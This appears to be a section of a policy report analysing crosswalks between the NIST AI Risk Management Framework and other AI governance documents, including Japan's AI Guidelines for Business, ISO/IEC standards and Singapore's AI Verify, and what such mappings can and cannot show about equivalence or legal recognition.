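A crosswalk refers to particular editions of two documents, and either can change. ISO/IEC 23894 is the clearest case. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) came out on the same day as the AI RMF and used the final draft of the standard. ISO/IEC published the finished standard later that year, but INCITS's replacement crosswalk did not appear until August 2025, about two and a half years after the original.

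The revision keeps all the old links and adds several clauses, including those on evaluating the risk management framework (5.6), identifying assets (6.4.2.2) and risk evaluation (6.4.4). INCITS also explains when a link covers a whole clause and when it covers only parts of one. It says that clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, has no counterpart in the AI RMF, whereas the older table left the clause out without comment. That judgement is debatable, since NIST's category Govern 5 is about engagement with the people who build, use or are affected by AI.

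Other tables on the list still need this kind of update. Microsoft's table refers to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and INCITS's table for ISO/IEC 42005 has the draft standard in its column heading. NIST's table from January 2023 refers to the European Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act, which the EU amended heavily before adopting it in 2024. The wording in that table may well have survived the amendments, but the table is not a reliable guide to the law.

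The two Singapore tables use different editions of AI Verify. The references under accountability stop at 9.5 in the 2023 table and reach 9.12.1 in the 2025 one, so a reader can't assume that a reference from the older table points to the same item in the newer edition.

The AI RMF will soon change too. NIST has instructions to remove its references to diversity, equity and inclusion, and the obvious place to start is Govern 3, the category on those subjects. Govern 3 or its subcategories have rows in the tables for ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42005, AI Verify (2023) and the Korean guidebook, and the Japanese crosswalk has a row on diversity.

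The framework's name may change. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which creates a terminology problem for governance programmes, according to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026). By the next day NIST's topic page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*, but it still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its existing name.

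## What a mapping shows about equivalence, and what it does not

J-AISI and NIST describe the value of crosswalks quite differently. J-AISI's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) claims that the comparison of concepts confirmed the interoperability of Japanese and American AI risk management. It also claims that people can use the AI RMF as a hub to cross-reference the Japanese guidelines with other countries' guidelines and international standards, because those documents already have crosswalks to the AI RMF.

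NIST says on its list of crosswalks that a listing is not an endorsement and does not imply that either document comprehensively covers the other's contents.

These positions are compatible, since interoperability doesn't require full coverage. A company that can reuse half of its AI RMF work for the Japanese guidelines still avoids a lot of duplicate work. But "confirmed" is a strong word for a comparison of texts. Confirming interoperability would require a trial in which a real company applies both frameworks and records how much of the work for one is good enough for the other, and J-AISI doesn't describe such a trial.

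The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) made more modest claims for the crosswalk in March 2025, and these are easier to accept. It said readers can compare the two countries on a particular point without reading both documents in full, readers can understand the frameworks better by seeing where the emphasis differs, and officials can use the results when they revise either text. The second and third uses are sound wherever a row describes a difference. The first works less well because most rows don't describe what either framework recommends.

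### Four claims about a match

When someone says that two provisions match, they could mean any of four things:

1. **Same topic.** Both provisions are about privacy, for example.
2. **Same meaning.** The important terms and ideas in them mean the same.
3. **Same action.** A company that does what one provision recommends has also done what the other recommends.
4. **Same legal effect.** A regulator or court that gives a company credit for following one must give it the same credit for following the other.

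None of these follows from the one before it. For example, the row on contestability, which is people's ability to challenge what an AI system does, matches Measure 3.3 in the American framework with the principle of transparency (Part 2.C.6) and ten passages from the appendices in the Japanese guidelines. Under Measure 3.3, users and affected communities have a way to report problems and appeal results, and the organisation uses this feedback in its evaluations. NIST lists no differences between the two sides.

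The row is good evidence that both frameworks address the topic, since the Japanese side chose the passages and knows its own guidelines. On meaning, it indicates only that nobody identified a major conceptual difference. It doesn't establish that the two frameworks recommend the same action. A bank could be transparent, explaining to a customer exactly why its model refused her a loan, and still give her no way to appeal. Some of the ten appendix passages may call for an appeals process, but a reader has to open them to find out. Neither framework creates legal duties, so there is no legal effect to compare.

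The crosswalk is better at showing that two provisions recommend different actions than that they recommend the same one. A company can tell from the decommissioning row, for instance, that following one framework's provision won't satisfy the other's, but it can't conclude from a row marked "No differences noted" that following one will satisfy the other.

### Labels for relationships

NIST has published guidance on making mappings between cybersecurity and privacy documents more informative. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) use the term "concept crosswalk" for a mapping that records only that two items are related. They think such mappings save people a little time by pointing them to relevant text, but users still need to read both documents to understand the relationship. This is hard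 to reconcile with J-AISI's suggestion that readers can skip the documents.

One of the more detailed mapping styles borrows its labels from set theory. It treats each provision as a set of contents and defines five possible relationships between two provisions. The last column of the table below applies these labels to the Japan–US comparison. Neither NIST nor J-AISI used these labels in that comparison, so the examples are only this report's reading of what they published.

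| Relationship of A to B | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content, though perhaps in different words | None is certain from the table alone |
| Subset of | B contains everything in A and more | AI GfB to AI RMF on adversarial attacks, where NIST adds red teaming |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B and more | AI GfB to AI RMF on deployment, where Japan adds incentives for reporting problems |
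| Intersects with | A and B overlap, but each has something the other lacks | Pre-trained models |
| No relationship | A and B have nothing in common | Probably the Japanese principle of fair competition and any AI RMF subcategory |

Each label also needs a rationale, which can be syntactic (how similar the wording is), semantic (how similar the meaning is) or functional (how similar the results of carrying out each are). Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two almost identical provisions on managing identities and credentials, one referring to "users" and the other to "individuals". The provisions intersect syntactically. They are semantically equal if the two words mean the same in their respective documents, but if users are only some of the individuals, the first provision is a subset of the second.

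The semantic rationale corresponds roughly to the claim about meaning, and the functional rationale roughly to the claim about action. No rationale covers legal effect, which depends on what a legislature or regulator has decided, not on how similar two texts are.

Another style of mapping records whether doing one thing helps to achieve another. The mapper can add that the first is an example of how to achieve the second, an integral part of it, or something that has to come before it. For example, red teaming is one way to evaluate a system's security, but there are others, so a company that hasn't done any red teaming may still have evaluated the system's security properly. This style would probably suit a company that wants to reuse its work.

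Crosswalk 2 has none of these labels. This is defensible because Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set theory style mainly for similar documents in which few pairs merely intersect. The AI RMF and the Japanese guidelines contain different kinds of statement, and a careful labeller might well write "intersects with" in most rows. Scarfone and colleagues also accept that a plain crosswalk makes sense when its makers have few resources.

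However, they advise anyone making a plain crosswalk to document who it is for, why those people would use it and how exhaustive it is, because the crosswalk doesn't otherwise explain its links. NIST states that Crosswalk 2 is meant to compare and contrast key concepts, but doesn't say who should use it or how complete its references to the Japanese guidelines are. A compliance officer therefore can't tell whether a short list of references means that the guidelines have little on a topic or that the list is incomplete.

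### How far mappings depend on the mapper

Deciding which passages of two documents correspond takes judgement. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024), which describes NIST's catalogue of mappings for cybersecurity and privacy, warns that people who look for relationships by hand have different opinions and so produce inconsistent links. Scarfone and colleagues suggest having other experts review a sample before the main work starts, and recording a reason for every link. The mismatch between J-AISI's slides and the published table shows why these steps matter.

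To measure reliability, researchers would need to have several people or AI models map the same two documents independently, count how often the links agreed, and correct for agreement by chance. A mapper's own confidence cannot replace this test. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) maps all 72 subcategories of the NIST framework to the AI Adoption Controls Framework. Saxton drafted the mapping with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it the next day. It concluded that the controls met 47 subcategories directly and 25 in part. Its confidence ratings were high for 62 subcategories, medium for ten and low for none.

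The distinction between direct and partial matches is useful, but the person who rated the links had also approved them. The ratings don't show whether another person would have rated the links the same way.

### Testing the hub

J-AISI's claim about the AI RMF as a hub depends on links carrying over from one table to the next. In general they don't. Suppose that three frameworks recommend the following:

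- Framework A: explain decisions and keep records.
- Framework B: keep records and test security.
- Framework C: test security and train staff.

Suppose there are three frameworks, A, B and C. A and B both recommend keeping records, B and C both recommend testing security, and A and C have nothing in common. A company that used B to link A to C might wrongly conclude that its records would help it with C.

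Some chains do work, and labels would show which ones:

| A and B | B and C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A is a subset of B | B is a subset of C | A is a subset of C |
| A is a superset of B | B intersects with C | A and C share something |
| A intersects with B | B is a subset of C | A and C share something |
| A is a subset of B | B is a superset of C | Nothing |
| A intersects with B | B intersects with C | Nothing |

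Without labels, a reader has to assume that any chain might be one of the last two.

NIST has a tool that makes chains like this for cybersecurity documents. Keller and colleagues show how someone can start from one requirement in a standard for protecting sensitive information, go through a control in NIST's main catalogue, and arrive at four outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. The person can then read those four instead of the whole framework. But they describe the results as neither verified nor authoritative. They also say that even when two provisions are labelled "equal", carrying out one doesn't imply compliance with the other.

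A chain of mappings from Japan to Singapore can lose precision, as the contestability row shows. The Japanese passages map to Measure 3.3, on reporting problems and appealing system outcomes. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and AI Verify* (2023) provides the next link, but it maps whole categories, so the reader has to move up from Measure 3.3 to Measure 3. Measure 3 covers tracking AI risks over time, and appeals are only one part of it.

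Measure 3 has 21 references to AI Verify beside it, counting each item in a range separately. They come under eight headings, including security, robustness, fairness and reproducibility, but not transparency, which is the Japanese principle in the row. The 11 Japanese references and 21 Singaporean ones make 231 possible pairs, and the tables don't show which are real matches. Many of the Singaporean references are probably there because of the other two subcategories in Measure 3, which have nothing to do with appeals.

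The chain works better for third parties, such as suppliers of data and models. The Japanese row on this topic includes every subcategory in Govern 6 and Map 4, so a reader loses nothing by moving up to those two categories. The row also includes one subcategory from Manage 3. Five AI Verify items appear beside all three categories: reproducibility 3.13, data governance 8.1 to 8.3 and accountability 9.5. Those five are a sensible place to start comparing Japanese and Singaporean advice on suppliers.

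J-AISI is therefore right that the AI RMF helps people find passages in other countries' documents, at least on some topics. Using it as a hub doesn't show that those passages agree, and on topics like contestability it may not lead people to the right ones.

### Changes since 2024

The Japanese half of the crosswalk is now three versions behind. The most significant additions in version 1.2 of the guidelines, from March 2026, concern AI agents and physical AI, according to Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), a law firm publication. MIC and METI define an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously towards a specific goal. Physical AI takes in information through sensors, works out how to achieve an objective and acts in the physical world, as a self-driving car does.

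MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a set of slides from shortly before the release, gives the details. The new risks include unintended actions, more routes for attackers, and agents that send internal data to outside systems. In response, the ministries want businesses to build human judgement into the process, give agents only the permissions they need, and restrict the tools they can connect to. Crosswalk 2 has no row for agents, though some of this advice would fit in its rows on human oversight and security.

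Other changes affect rows that already exist:

- **Explainability.** The ministries now warn developers that when a language model gives reasons for its decision, it is producing something plausible and not describing its internal logic. This arguably brings the guidelines closer to NIST, which defines explainability in terms of the mechanisms behind a system's operation.
- **Fairness.** Discriminatory output has moved from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, because technical characteristics alone can't settle whether an output is discriminatory.
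- **Roles.** Fine-tuning a model is explicitly a developer's job. Advice on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up outside data before it answers, has moved from the developers' appendix to the providers'. A reference in the crosswalk to the developers' appendix may therefore lead to a passage that has lost some of its content.

The 2024 crosswalk, still the only Japanese one on NIST's list in mid-2026, reflects none of these changes.

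The NIST framework has changed less so far. In August 2026 NIST was still working on the revision the White House had requested, and Saxton's November 2026 mapping still uses version 1.0. Meanwhile, NIST has been adding to the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

However, NIST's vocabulary has already changed. In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for super intelligence. This change shows why a mapping needs a rationale. It makes the American wording less like the Japanese, but the meaning may be much the same, depending on how NIST defines SI.

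New guidance on incidents could matter more. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people and includes, among areas for future work, clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Japan's guidelines already divide their advice by similar roles. If NIST does this work, the two countries' approaches to incidents could become easier to compare, but someone would have to redo the incident row of the crosswalk.

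### Legal recognition

Governments that want compliance with one set of rules to count under another can use legal instruments such as mutual recognition agreements. Japan and the United States have had one for telecommunications equipment since 2008. Each country accepts tests and certificates from approved bodies in the other. The two countries' technical rules can remain different, because a Japanese body can test a product against the American rules. The governments recognise the competence of the tester, which a table comparing the rules could not establish.

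Article 40 of the EU AI Act creates a presumption of conformity. If a high-risk AI system conforms to a harmonised European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. A standard gets this status through a formal EU process. A crosswalk from the AI RMF to such a standard might help a company prepare, but the company would still have to conform to the standard itself to benefit from the presumption.

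Some American states have given the NIST framework direct legal weight. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025, protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it also substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile. Compliance with another "nationally or internationally recognized" risk management framework for AI also qualifies. A Japanese company could argue that the AI GfB qualify and cite the crosswalk in support, but a Texas court would have to decide.

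Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, came closer to a test of equivalence. It gave credit for following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, and for following other recognised frameworks if they were "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the Act's own requirements. Because the Act compared those other frameworks with its own requirements, even a perfect match between the Japanese guidelines and the AI RMF would not have shown that the guidelines qualified. Legislators postponed the Act in 2025 and continued to debate its contents, so this example may not reflect current Colorado law.

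J-AISI treats conformity assessment as a separate project, and its plan for that project does not use the crosswalk. Its March 2025 slides include plans for a working group that would interview companies, run pilot assessments and then design a working scheme. J-AISI wants to find ways to assess a company's management system and its AI products together, because it thinks the technology changes too quickly for separate assessments to keep up. It expected this idea to feature in ISO/IEC 42007, a standard on conformity assessment for AI. Work on the standard began in February 2025 and was due to take about three years.
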